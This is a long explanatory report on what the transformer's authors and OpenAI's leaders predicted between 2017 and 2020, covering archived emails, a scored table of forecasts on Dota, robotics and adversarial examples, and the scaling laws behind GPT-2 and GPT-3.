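Vaswani recalls a strong hunch, while they were writing the paper, that they had found something more general than translation. Yet the Financial Times' *Transformers* (2023) describes him as amazed that a transformer could generate classical piano music about as well as the best models of the time, and quotes him calling ChatGPT a "black swan event". These memories are compatible, since a person can expect a method to be general and still be astonished by each thing it does. Niki Parmar, more modestly, told the Financial Times that she found out after publication that the model could write long, Wikipedia-like pages, which earlier models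 had struggled with.

Noam Shazeer's foresight is the hardest to judge. In The Batch's *AI Transformed*, an interview given after GPT-3, he was asked whether the transformer's impact had surprised him. He called it a better tool for understanding language, and said he had been "very pleasantly surprised by transfer learning", which "really kicked off with BERT", a Google model from 2018. Transfer learning means training a model once with a lot of compute, then adapting it to many different problems with little more. Much of the transformer's later value came from this. Shazeer had written more of the successful version than almost anyone, and he had nothing to gain by admitting surprise, so his answer deserves more weight than a recollection of having foreseen the impact.

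But Łukasz Kaiser recalls that, around the time of publication, Shazeer proposed to Google's executives that the company abandon its search index and train a huge transformer in its place. Kaiser says that even he thought this was ridiculous. If the story is accurate, two of the eight authors disagreed sharply about how important their invention was. The story may also be consistent with the interview, since Shazeer could have expected one enormous network to be good at answering questions without expecting it to adapt so easily to everything else.

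The authors' later careers are weak evidence for the modest accounts. Polosukhin left in 2017 to found a start-up that aimed to teach computers to write code, then turned it into a blockchain company. Gomez stayed at Google until 2019, and Vaswani, Parmar and Shazeer until 2021. People who were sure in 2017 that they had the basis of a new industry might have left sooner, although they would have needed a great deal of compute and investors who agreed with them.

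### What OpenAI and Google did with it

OpenAI's path to the transformer began with a recurrent network. In Levy's *What Does OpenAI Really Want?* (2023), the researcher Alec Radford says he was looking for any use for language models. He first trained one on two billion Reddit comments, but it failed. He then trained another to predict the next character in about 100 million Amazon reviews. Radford says it was "a complete surprise" that one part of the network learned to track whether a review was positive or negative without anyone labelling the reviews for it.

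By his own account, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was less surprised. In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), an interview with NVIDIA's Jensen Huang, he says he already believed that a network that predicts text well enough must learn the hidden structure behind it, and that the result confirmed this. The model was an LSTM, so OpenAI had a reason to train language models on unlabelled text before it had the transformer.

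Levy calls the transformer paper "unheralded" and counts Sutskever among a handful of people who understood its power. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Levy that Sutskever's reaction to the paper was "That's what we've been waiting for". Radford says that after switching to the new design he made "more progress in two weeks than I did over the past two years".

One peer reviewer of Vaswani and colleagues' paper wrote in 2017 that the work was "already the talk of the community", that many people were trying to replicate it, and that it would affect language processing almost instantly. This is a stronger forecast than anything the authors put in print. The reviewer had only the paper and the code to work from, and had spent a lot of time rebuilding the model. The other two reviewers liked the paper but made no such prediction.

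How quickly OpenAI was convinced is also uncertain. Brockman and Sutskever both described an immediate reaction, but only in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the transformer famous. They may well have been excited in 2017, though their later recollections can't prove it.

The records are better from June 2018, when OpenAI published GPT-1. It had 117 million parameters and learned to predict text from about 7,000 unpublished books before OpenAI tuned it on specific tasks. OpenAI's *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning* (2018) described GPT-1 as "a combination of two existing ideas", transformers and pretraining. OpenAI hoped others would try the approach on larger and more varied collections of text, so it had put the direction it took with GPT-2 and GPT-3 in writing before it released them.

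OpenAI also tested how much each idea contributed. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018), replacing the transformer with an LSTM lowered the average score by 5.6 points, though the LSTM did better on one dataset. Removing the pretraining lowered the score much more, by 14.8%. The comparison isn't quite fair to recurrent networks, because the LSTM had only one layer. Even so, a reader of these results in 2018 would have concluded that pretraining was the bigger discovery and that the transformer helped. This fits Shazeer's remark about transfer learning, the half of the combination that he hadn't expected and that his own paper lacked.

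Radford, who was as close to GPT-1 as anyone, also kept underestimating the combination. He remembers a late night at the office when he repeatedly said he was pretty sure the model couldn't do some task, wrote a quick test, and found that it sort of could.

Google's BERT came out later in 2018. The original transformer had two halves, an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. GPT-1 used a version of the decoder and predicted the next word. BERT used the encoder and learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, which makes it good at interpreting a sentence but poor at writing one. Google began using it in search the following year, and Vaswani calls this a very important moment for practical AI. So Google saw value in the transformer early, but mainly for improving its existing products, and it held back the chatbots it built on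 the same design.

### Could anyone have known?

A strong defence of the authors is that nobody could have known in 2017, because the transformer became so valuable only when companies spent enormous sums on scale. Shazeer told The Batch that training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, some 13,000 times as many as the larger translation model. The authors had compared models that differed in size by a factor of less than eight, which couldn't show whether the improvement would continue through another factor of several hundred. They also didn't control the money. Adam D'Angelo, a member of OpenAI's board, told Levy that exploiting the transformer meant running a lab more like an engineering organisation, with researchers giving up their own elegant projects for tedious shared work. That management decision was hard to foresee from a translation benchmark.

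But the authors could have made a conditional forecast without knowing whether anyone would pay for the training, such as "if someone trains this on a thousand times more text and compute, it will write usable essays". None of the 2017 publications contains one. The authors knew that their design trained faster on parallel chips, since this was their main argument for it, and faster training makes scale affordable. Some of them were already interested in size, and their paper cites *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, an earlier 2017 paper with Shazeer as first author.

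There may also have been less to foresee about the transformer itself than its later success suggests. At the 2024 panel, Shazeer compared recurrent networks to the steam engine and transformers to internal combustion, and said the industrial revolution could have run on steam but it would have been a pain. On that view, large language models might have arrived without the transformer, only later and at greater cost, and the main thing the authors failed to predict was the power of pretraining and scale.

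The closest thing to a conditional forecast is the pitch Kaiser remembers Shazeer making to Google's executives. If someone still has a copy in their email, it would be better evidence of what the authors knew than all the interviews since.

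## What did OpenAI's leaders predict in private between 2016 and 2018?

Between 2016 and 2018, OpenAI's leaders made at least a dozen private predictions with deadlines, and nearly all of them turned out to be wrong. They expected general AI to come from programs competing in simulated games, and wrote little about the language models that later made the lab famous. But they came to expect that compute would matter a great deal, and they were mostly right about that.

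The evidence here is better than for the transformer because it consists of emails written at the time. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, provided most of its early funding and left its board in February 2018. He later sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the case made many of their emails public. OpenAI (2024) published others in its defence, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects both sets.

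### Predictions and outcomes

Most of the predictions come from updates that Ilya Sutskever sent Musk in June and July 2017. Several concern Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five that people also play one-on-one. Another concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a neural network misidentify them. The table leaves out forecasts too vague to score, such as Sutskever's promise in February 2016 of a "conventionally significant result" within six to nine months.

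| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, 12 June 2017 | OpenAI solves one-on-one Dota 2 | July 2017 | A month late: its bot beat top professionals in August 2017 |
| Sutskever, 12 June 2017 | A robot hand solves a Rubik's cube, spins a pen or rolls Chinese exercise balls | December 2017 | Missed; cube in October 2019 |
| Sutskever, 12 July 2017 | OpenAI completely solves adversarial examples | End of August 2017 | Missed; still unsolved in 2026 |
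| Sutskever, 12 July 2017 | Robotics is "completely solved" | July 2020 | Missed; still unsolved in 2026 |
| Sutskever, 12 July 2017 | AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | Missed; happened by 2026 |
| Sutskever, 12 July 2017 | AIs consistently win programming contests | July 2020 | Missed; happened in 2025–2026 |
| Sutskever, 12 July 2017 | Convincing chatbots exist | July 2020 | Probably missed; ChatGPT in 2022 |
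| Sutskever, 20 July 2017 | The physical hand solves a Rubik's cube | September 2017 | Missed; October 2019 |
| Sutskever, 20 July 2017 | The Dota bot beats all humans one-on-one | August 2017 | Nearly: the best professionals lost, but other players found ways to win |
| Brockman, 31 January 2018 | OpenAI solves AI safety, at least in outline | January 2021 | Missed |
| Altman, 17 December 2018 | OpenAI plays a professional Dota team with no restrictions on the game | March 2019 | April 2019, with restrictions; OpenAI won |
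| Altman, 17 December 2018 | OpenAI shows the hand handling a cube, a pen and balls | March 2019 | Missed; cube in October 2019 |
| Altman, 17 December 2018 | A hope: AI that writes short stories, and a good dialogue bot | End of 2019 | Stories in 2019, dialogue bot in 2022 |

None of these predictions came with a probability, so it is hard to say how overconfident the three men were. Excluding Altman's hope, the table covers nine subjects, since several rows concern the same bot or the same hand. Judged generously, the predictions about two of them came true, one-on-one Dota and chatbots. Chatbots count because GPT-3 came out just before the deadline and could hold a basic conversation. If "will" and "should" had meant an 80% chance, and the subjects were independent, there would be about a 1 in 3,000 chance of two or fewer successes out of nine. If the words had meant 50%, the chance would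 be about 9%. These figures are rough because the subjects weren't really independent, as most relied on faster hardware, but they suggest Musk should have taken "will" to mean a 50% chance at most.

Most of the predicted advances happened, but they usually took two to five times as long as expected: 60 days instead of 30 for the Dota bot, 28 months instead of six for the hand, and about eight years instead of three for the programming contests. The estimate for the cube was much further off. Sutskever allowed about ten weeks, until September 2017, and it took 27 months.

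### Why Dota went better than the robot hand

Sutskever's Dota forecast looks better given how weak the bot was when he made it. The bot learned through self-play, with rewards for winning and for smaller signs of progress such as staying healthy. The team also gave it a little help by choosing which items it could buy and training one opening manoeuvre separately. In May, a tester who ranked above only about 15% of players said he was improving faster than the bot, according to the timeline in OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017). The bot had just beaten this tester when Sutskever promised to solve the game in a month.

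By 8 July 2017, OpenAI's Dota 2 bot could barely win a game against a semi-professional ranked above 99.99% of players. Between 7 and 11 August it beat several professionals, including SumaiL, the top one-on-one player, whom it beat 6–0. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced the last of these wins, against former world champion Danylo "Dendi" Ishutin on stage at the game's biggest tournament. Morris (2017) reported in *Fortune* that Musk called Dota "vastly more complex" than chess and Go, though the bot had played only the one-on-one version.

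Sutskever was off by a month in predicting when the bot would rise from near the bottom of the rankings to the top. Few people watching it in early June would have predicted that it could do so in as little as two months. The professionals who played it on 7 August all thought SumaiL would find a way to beat it. Like the Go players before Lee Sedol's match, they judged the version they had seen, and the bot improved within days.

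On 20 July Sutskever also told Musk, wrongly, that the bot was "no longer exploitable". After the professional matches, OpenAI let players at the tournament try anything they liked against the bot, and in more than 1,000 games they found three kinds of trick that worked. In one, the player lured the game's computer-controlled soldiers into chasing them around the map until the bot's tower fell. The bot had trained against copies of itself, which presumably never did this. AlphaGo's ratings had misled DeepMind for much the same reason.

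The robot hand was a harder problem because success in simulation had to carry over to a physical object. In June 2017 Sutskever was counting on an algorithm called hindsight experience replay, which learns from failed attempts by treating whatever the robot achieved as if it had been the goal. On 20 July he reported that the hand could solve the cube in simulation and that the real one would do so in September. A year after that report, the physical hand could only turn a block. MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube* explains that a simulation never matches the real world exactly, and that the mismatch matters more as the robot and its task get more complex.

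*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) credits the eventual success to a purpose-built robot platform and a new method, automatic domain randomization. Training starts in one simulated environment. Whenever the network does well enough, the program widens the range of conditions, such as cube size or finger friction. The network therefore has to learn to adapt to new conditions, which helps it handle a real cube. Sutskever made his forecast before this method existed, so he was in effect predicting that his colleagues wouldn't need it.

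In October 2019 the robot hand was still far from reliable. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) reports a success rate of 60% for moderately scrambled cubes and 20% for the hardest ones. Critics quoted in *Cube Controversy* also objected that a conventional algorithm found the solution, so the network had learned only to carry out the moves, and that sensors inside the cube tracked its parts. OpenAI had disclosed that it used the algorithm. The result was impressive as a demonstration of dexterity, which was OpenAI's aim, but Sutskever's deadline for completely solving robotics was nine months away.

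The promise about adversarial examples failed most completely. Sutskever wrote on 12 July that a defence was "starting to work" on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and that OpenAI would finish it by the end of August. Eight days later he told Musk that the lab had released a new adversarial example that fooled a camera from every angle. OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) called the problem "far from solved".

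The early result may have been real but misleading. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that researchers can't check every possible change to an image. Researchers run the strongest attacks they know, so the measured robustness is only an upper limit, and a better attack can lower it. One standard network in the paper recognised about 95% of ordinary test pictures, but its score fell to zero once an attacker could shift each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

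Salvatore and his co-authors also suggest why the problem is so hard to solve. Each small colour picture in their main test consists of 3,072 numbers, so one can think of it as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Natural pictures of cats vary in only about 20 of those dimensions. The pictures that the network confidently calls cats vary in about 3,060, and most look like noise to a person. They fill so much of the space that nearly any picture, even one of a truck, is very close to one that the network calls a cat. If this is right, a defence has to change what the network counts as a cat, which is a much bigger job than blocking the known attacks.

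So Sutskever had early, private evidence that all three projects were feasible, and each time he underestimated the work that remained. Dota largely needed more training and compute, plus fixes that took days. The robot hand needed a new method, and solving adversarial examples apparently requires an understanding that nobody has yet. Insiders who see a result first can't tell from it which of these a project will need.

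### The three-year list

Sutskever's forecasts for July 2020 covered the whole field, so he had less private evidence to go on. His programming forecast is the easiest to track. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reported that an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest in September 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini model solved 10 of the 12, also enough for a gold medal (Google DeepMind, 2025).

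"Consistently" was still too strong in 2025, when Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat an OpenAI model at a contest in Tokyo. Dębiak used to work for OpenAI, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel*, and *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, Farhi and colleagues, 2019) lists him among the people who built the Dota bots. In 2026, an OpenAI system beat all the human finalists in the same event's algorithm division, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) presented a system that scored 535.4 out of 600 on that year's problems for the International Olympiad in Informatics, where the best human contestant scored 498.27.

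Sutskever said three years when the answer was eight or nine. That was a moderate error by the standards of 2017, when many people would have given much later dates for machines winning such contests or proving famous conjectures. But he was advising someone on how to spend money over the next few years, and for that purpose the difference mattered a lot. He also correctly predicted that no chatbot would pass the Turing test by 2020, meaning that a judge chatting by text would still be able to tell it from a person, so he was not simply predicting that everything would happen soon.

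### Were they only trying to impress Musk?

OpenAI depended on Musk's money, so its leaders had a reason to exaggerate. The email of 12 July 2017 is partly a funding request, in which Sutskever asks to expand from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, for up to $12 million plus $5–6 million in running costs. Brockman had reason not to dwell on doubts in his email of January 2018, because he was replying to a message in which Musk had said OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google".

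The predictions with short deadlines are less likely to have been exaggerated to impress Musk, because he could soon check them. He would know by the end of September whether the hand had solved the cube. Exaggeration is more likely in the three-year list, which carried much less risk of embarrassment.

Brockman also made a prediction in his private journal, which he didn't write for Musk. Musk's lawyers obtained the journal, and OpenAI accuses them of cherry-picking from it in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which prints longer extracts. In November 2017, after the September deadline had passed, Brockman wrote, "hypothesis: after robot hand and 5v5, totally diff world" ("5v5" meant the full Dota game). He was thinking about how OpenAI could raise money, and he seems to have sincerely believed that these two projects would transform its prospects.

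The leaders were better at forecasting outcomes they controlled, such as hiring, than technical progress, such as when a robot would stop dropping things. In January 2018, Brockman planned for a staff of 100 by the end of the year, and a draft announcement from March 2019 gives the number as about 100.

### Self-play as the path to general AI

The update of 12 June 2017 has a section headed "Self play as a key path to AGI". OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Sutskever argued that an agent competing with others of its own ability always faces a challenge of the right difficulty. Its opponents improve as it does, so it has to keep getting smarter "without bound". A game with simple rules can have an immensely complex best strategy, so the designers get intelligence out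 without having to put much in.

OpenAI made the same case publicly in *More on Dota 2*, which argued that a system trained on human examples can only be as good as the examples, while self-play produces better data as the agent improves. This was reasonable in 2017, because AlphaGo had become superhuman partly through self-play and the Dota bot was improving fast with little human guidance.

In July, Sutskever gave rough dates for this path. He wrote that in "as little as four years" an overnight experiment could use enough compute to have a real chance of producing AGI, given the right algorithm. Researchers would find that algorithm within another two to four years of experiments "in a competitive multiagent simulation". This implies AGI between 2023 and 2025 at the earliest. The dates are too hedged to score, but he clearly expected the algorithm to come from multiagent simulation, which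 is not how OpenAI developed its most capable systems.

On the same day, 12 June, researchers posted two papers on arXiv, where they share work before formal publication. One was Google's transformer paper, and the other, by OpenAI and DeepMind researchers, introduced the method of learning from human feedback that OpenAI later used to make its chatbots. Sutskever mentions neither in his update. The omission is weak evidence of what he foresaw, because he was reporting on his lab's main projects and could hardly have digested a Google paper that came out that day. The human-feedback work may have been one of the "cool smaller projects" he mentions at the end.

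Brockman's email to Musk of 31 January 2018 is better evidence, because he had had seven months to think about the transformer. He wrote that OpenAI had a "credible path (self-play in a competitive multiagent environment)" that Dota and AlphaGo had validated. His list of the field's main achievements of the past five years began with two "major demonstrations", OpenAI's Dota bot and AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without any human games. Below these he named eight breakthroughs popular with practitioners, including systems for generating images, producing speech and playing Atari games.

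Brockman's list includes machine translation but not the transformer. He credits the translation result to Sutskever's earlier work at Google, which used recurrent networks. Yet in 2023 Brockman recalled that Sutskever had greeted the transformer as what they'd been waiting for. The list and the recollection could both be accurate if Sutskever was excited about a tool and Brockman was listing results. Brockman was also trying to show that OpenAI had hired well, and three of the eight entries are the work of people he marks as "now at OpenAI". Even so, if the two men had thought in January 2018 that the transformer was the key to AGI, an email about OpenAI's strategy for the next three years would have been a natural place to say so.

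In April 2018 Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, relayed from a conversation with Altman that the five-player Dota bot was doing better than expected. Its sharp improvement was "apparently" making people at OpenAI worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. The account is second-hand and gives no numbers. The worry reportedly came from progress on a video game, less than two months before OpenAI published GPT-1.

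These absences may reflect what the parties to the lawsuit chose to release. The parties were arguing over promises about money and control, so they had no obvious reason to select forecasts for being right or wrong. The predictions in the emails are therefore a fairly unbiased sample. But an enthusiastic message about the transformer could easily have gone unreleased because it helped neither side. Sutskever's updates were supposed to come every two weeks, but the collection has only two under that heading.

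### Did reinforcement learning win in the end?

A defender of the 2017 view could point to the reasoning models that OpenAI and its competitors have released since 2024, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Labs train them partly by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with a reward, often on problems where a computer can check the answer. The Dota bot also learned by reinforcement learning. The argument that human examples limit how well a model can perform also looks good now that reasoning models beat the best human programmers.

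Sutskever and Brockman were partly right. They saw that a system could not go far beyond its teachers without learning from its own attempts. But reasoning models are first pretrained on human writing, a stage missing from the two men's account of the path to AGI. These models also practise mostly on fixed problems and lack opponents that improve alongside them, which Sutskever called the "magical" part of self-play.

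The later recipe is closer to the original AlphaGo, which first imitated human players and then improved by playing, than to AlphaZero, the system on Brockman's list. In July 2017 Sutskever had named several ideas that were still missing, the first being how a system could use what it knows about one thing to learn another. Pretraining later provided much of this ability, though Sutskever had expected it to come from other methods.

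Reinforcement learning isn't always the last step either. Ginsburg tuned the larger of two models for programming contests only on worked solutions, without reinforcement learning at that stage. A version of this larger model outscored every human at the 2026 Olympiad. The counterexample is imperfect because other models wrote the solutions and may themselves have learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

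### The growing weight on compute

Sutskever's views on hardware changed a lot in seventeen months. In February 2016 he told Musk that AI was out of reach because the field lacked key ideas. He wrote that computers might also be too slow, "but we can't tell". He thought big computer clusters were worth having but played "a less important role" than top people.

By June 2017 he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. He explained that large clusters had once been useful only for running many small experiments side by side, so a university could compete with Google. Researchers had recently learned to use hundreds of chips for a single experiment, which raised the size of the smallest competitive cluster by a factor of 10 to 100. In July he wrote that slow computers might explain all past failures to build AGI. In his view, the ideas behind neural networks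 had been "right all along", and given enough hardware, people would find whatever else they needed.

This was a good forecast, and it mattered more than the missed deadlines. It led OpenAI's leaders to conclude that they would need billions of dollars, and eventually to change the company's structure to raise the money. In 2017, their colleague Dario Amodei also wrote a document about the importance of compute.

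It is less clear how much these predictions depended on inside information. The team learned from its Dota work that adding machines kept improving the bot, which outsiders couldn't see. But Sutskever's other evidence came from Google and Facebook, and it included a paper that a careful outsider could also have read, in which Facebook trained an image network on 256 chips with almost no loss of efficiency. Sutskever was also asking for 4,400 more chips, which gave him an interest in believing that chips were what mattered.

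One detail of the theory didn't hold up. Sutskever argued that breakthroughs come from models that take seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of longer experiments. But OpenAI's own five-player Dota system trained for about ten months. The team managed this with a technique it called surgery, which let it change the network or the game without restarting training.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's first researchers, had reached a similar view of compute by January 2018. By then he had moved to Tesla, Musk's car company. He wrote to Musk that compute would be necessary for AGI and "possibly even sufficient", and that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. The transformer was seven months old, but apparently he didn't think it changed this. He concluded that only a merger with Tesla could give OpenAI funding on Google's scale within a decade. He was right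 that the winner would need enormous amounts of money, but wrong that OpenAI could get it only through Tesla.

### Altman's hope and Musk's 0%

The first prominent mention of language is in Altman's update of 17 December 2018, where it comes third, after Dota and the robot hand. He wrote that OpenAI was making fast progress, and that he hoped it could generate short stories and a good dialogue bot the following year. OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write short stories of a kind, in February 2019. Altman had probably seen early versions, in which case he was partly describing a result he already had. The dialogue bot took almost four years, until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

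Altman also hoped that this kind of learning would lead to image classifiers that never make a mistake a human wouldn't. Models still fall short of this because adversarial examples can fool them. The passage between his two hopes is redacted, so he may have written more about language that day than is public.

Musk replied that it sounded good. Nine days later he said that "without a dramatic change in execution and resources", the probability of OpenAI being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He wrote that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough, because OpenAI needed billions a year immediately.

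Musk's forecast is hard to score because it applied only if OpenAI's resources did not change dramatically. In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investment, and Microsoft put in $1 billion that July. If that counts as a dramatic change, the forecast was never tested. But Musk had written in his email that OpenAI needed billions a year. By that standard he was wrong, since Microsoft's investment was well short of that amount and GPT-3 appeared within twelve months of it.

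Zero was a poor choice because a common scoring method takes the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. If the event occurs, a forecast of 1% scores badly, but a forecast of 0% scores minus infinity, which no later success can offset. Musk probably meant the figure rhetorically, since he ended by saying he really hoped he was wrong. He had also left the board and was pursuing AI at Tesla, having wanted to merge OpenAI into that company. In February 2016, when the competitor was DeepMind, he had advised Sutskever that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors".

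## How much of GPT-3 was predicted before it was trained?

By early 2020, researchers at OpenAI could forecast fairly accurately how well a much larger language model would predict the next piece of a text. They also suspected that such a model would be better at learning new tasks from examples, and GPT-3 was. But they couldn't forecast which skills GPT-3 would have, such as arithmetic or writing code, and those skills were much of what impressed people when it came out.

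In their 2017 emails, OpenAI's leaders already considered compute very important, but they had no formula for how much a model would improve with more of it. Researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu, and then at OpenAI, developed such formulas over the next two and a half years.

### Baidu's learning curves

The formulas predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it guesses the next token (a word or part of one). The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. A *p* of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a *p* of 1% gives 4.61. Researchers average this over a large amount of text that the model hasn't trained on. No model can reach an average of zero, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue.

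At Baidu, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks on larger and larger portions of the same data and measured how the error fell. They did this for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, using about 50 years' worth of graphics-chip time. In all four, the error followed a power law:

error = *a* × *m*^*b*

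Here *m* is the amount of training data, *a* is a constant, and *b* is a negative number that determines how quickly the error falls. For models that predict the next word, *b* was about −0.066, so ten times as much text cut the loss by 14%. For image recognition it was about −0.31, so ten times as many pictures roughly halved the error rate.

Better network designs lowered the whole curve but didn't make it steeper. For example, two different kinds of recurrent network had almost the same exponent when predicting words. Hestness and colleagues concluded that using more data and larger models would probably improve accuracy by a predictable amount, and they recommended this as a less risky complement to looking for new designs.

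Baidu researchers published "Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically" in December 2017, so the basic idea of predictable scaling was not OpenAI's secret. But the Baidu team didn't foresee anything like GPT-3. By their formula, halving a word-level language model's loss would take tens of thousands of times as much text, and they wrote that language models would need significantly more data to become significantly better. They valued language models mainly as components of speech recognition and translation systems. They were right in a narrow sense that better language models were feasible, but they didn't forecast how significant those models would be.

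### From GPT-2 to a formula for compute

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, about 13 times as many as GPT-1, and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text. It could write coherent passages but also produced gibberish. OpenAI at first withheld the full model over concerns about misuse.

GPT-2 could also attempt some tasks without any tuning, but did them badly. Brown and colleagues report that it answered only 4% of the questions correctly on Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge. On a test of conversational questions about a passage, it scored 55, more than 35 points below the best systems of 2020. They wrote that the approach needed substantial improvement to be practical.

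Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-2 and later led the GPT-3 project, saw more promising signs. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a podcast interview from February 2026, he recalls giving a model of that period a list of house sizes and prices. The model continued the pattern, in effect fitting a line to the numbers, though nobody had trained it to do that. "Not great, but it does it," he says. This is a recollection, but it fits the GPT-2 scores, which also showed that the ability was present but weak.

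In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published the formula that OpenAI is best known for. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on an enlarged version of GPT-2's text. One of their results relates loss to compute:

L = (C₀ / C)^α

- L is the loss.
- C is the compute used for training, in petaflop/s-days. One of these is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.
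- C₀ is a constant from the fit, about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days. It has no deeper meaning, and depends on how the researchers split text into tokens.
- α is the exponent, about 0.050.

The formula applies when researchers choose the best model size for their compute and have enough text. With one petaflop/s-day, it gives a loss of about 2.66, equivalent to giving the right token a 7% chance every time. With 100 petaflop/s-days, the loss is about 2.11, equivalent to a 12% chance. Each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 100^(−0.05), or about 0.79, which is a cut of about 21%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times.

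These returns were poor by most standards but very regular. The relation held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, and the shape of the network hardly mattered. A transformer with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's design, which had 48 narrower ones. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign that the improvement was ending, though they noted that it must end eventually. They wrote that they expected larger models to perform better than current ones.

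That sentence was published in January, four months before the GPT-3 paper, and all ten people who wrote it also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. The formula came from models with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, so it was a real extrapolation. It was an imperfect forecast, though, because GPT-3's training may already have begun by January.

Kaplan and colleagues' work on scaling also influenced how OpenAI built GPT-3. They recommended that a lab with more compute use most of it for a larger model and only a little for more text. Brown and colleagues followed this advice and trained much larger models on much less text than was usual. DeepMind's researchers later favoured more text for each parameter in their work on the Chinchilla model. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) tries to resolve the disagreement. OpenAI's researchers were right that scale would help, but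 they probably didn't find the best way to use the compute.

### What the GPT-3 paper tested

Brown and colleagues thought it "plausible" that few-shot learning would improve with scale as strongly as the loss did, because a model has to store many skills in its parameters to recognise which one a prompt calls for. To test this, they trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens, and called the largest one GPT-3.

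In a few-shot test, the researchers put typically 10 to 100 solved examples in the prompt, followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the text. Its parameters don't change, so whatever it learns from the examples doesn't carry over to the next prompt.

GPT-3's loss was almost exactly as expected. The new models extended the earlier trend by two more orders of magnitude of compute, and Brown and colleagues saw "only a slight (if any) departure" from the power law. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a later forecast, in which OpenAI used models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute to predict GPT-4's final loss shortly after its training began. The prediction was very accurate.

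Few-shot learning also improved with scale, but much less evenly. The table gives accuracy in percent on five of the tests.

| Test | Best earlier system | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA: give the last word of a passage | 68.0 | 76.2 | 86.4 |
| TriviaQA: answer trivia questions | 68.0 | 64.3 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions: answer factual questions | 45.5 | 14.4 | 41.5 |
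| Natural Questions: answer factual questions | 44.5 | 14.6 | 29.9 |
| HellaSwag: choose the best ending | 85.6 | 78.9 | 79.3 |

GPT-3's win on TriviaQA was remarkable because the earlier question-answering system had been trained specifically for these tests and could look things up in 21 million documents. But the examples hardly helped on HellaSwag, and GPT-3 also did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one statement follows from another.

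Whether examples in the prompt helped depended heavily on the model's size. On LAMBADA, examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points and raised GPT-3's by 10. With examples, a version with 2.7 billion parameters beat the previous record holder, which had 17 billion. Averaged over 42 tests, accuracy rose faster with size when the prompt contained examples than when it didn't. This supports the hypothesis that larger models learn more from examples, though Brown and colleagues warn against treating the average as a rigorous measure.

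Other researchers had noticed that doubling the size of a model had recently improved the record on LAMBADA by only 1.5 points, and had concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". Brown and colleagues quote this and reply that the path still looks promising, since GPT-3 beat the record by 8 points even without examples in its prompt. With examples, it beat the record by 18. The sceptics had extrapolated from two results on one test. OpenAI's researchers had better evidence, a trend in the loss across many models, but by January 2020 that was public too.

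### The skills that the formula left out

No one can tell from a lower loss what a model will be able to do. All eight GPT-3 models trained on the same number of tokens, so going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters took roughly 13 times the compute. By the formula, that should cut the loss by about 12%, but nobody could have worked out from this figure how well the larger model would do arithmetic.

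*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 80% for GPT-3. A researcher who had tested only models up to GPT-2's size would have seen accuracy stay near zero.

They give two more examples from other labs. On a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, where guessing scores 25%, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, while the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%. Among Google models that write short programs, the share of correct programs rose from 6% to 13% when the model roughly doubled in size, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

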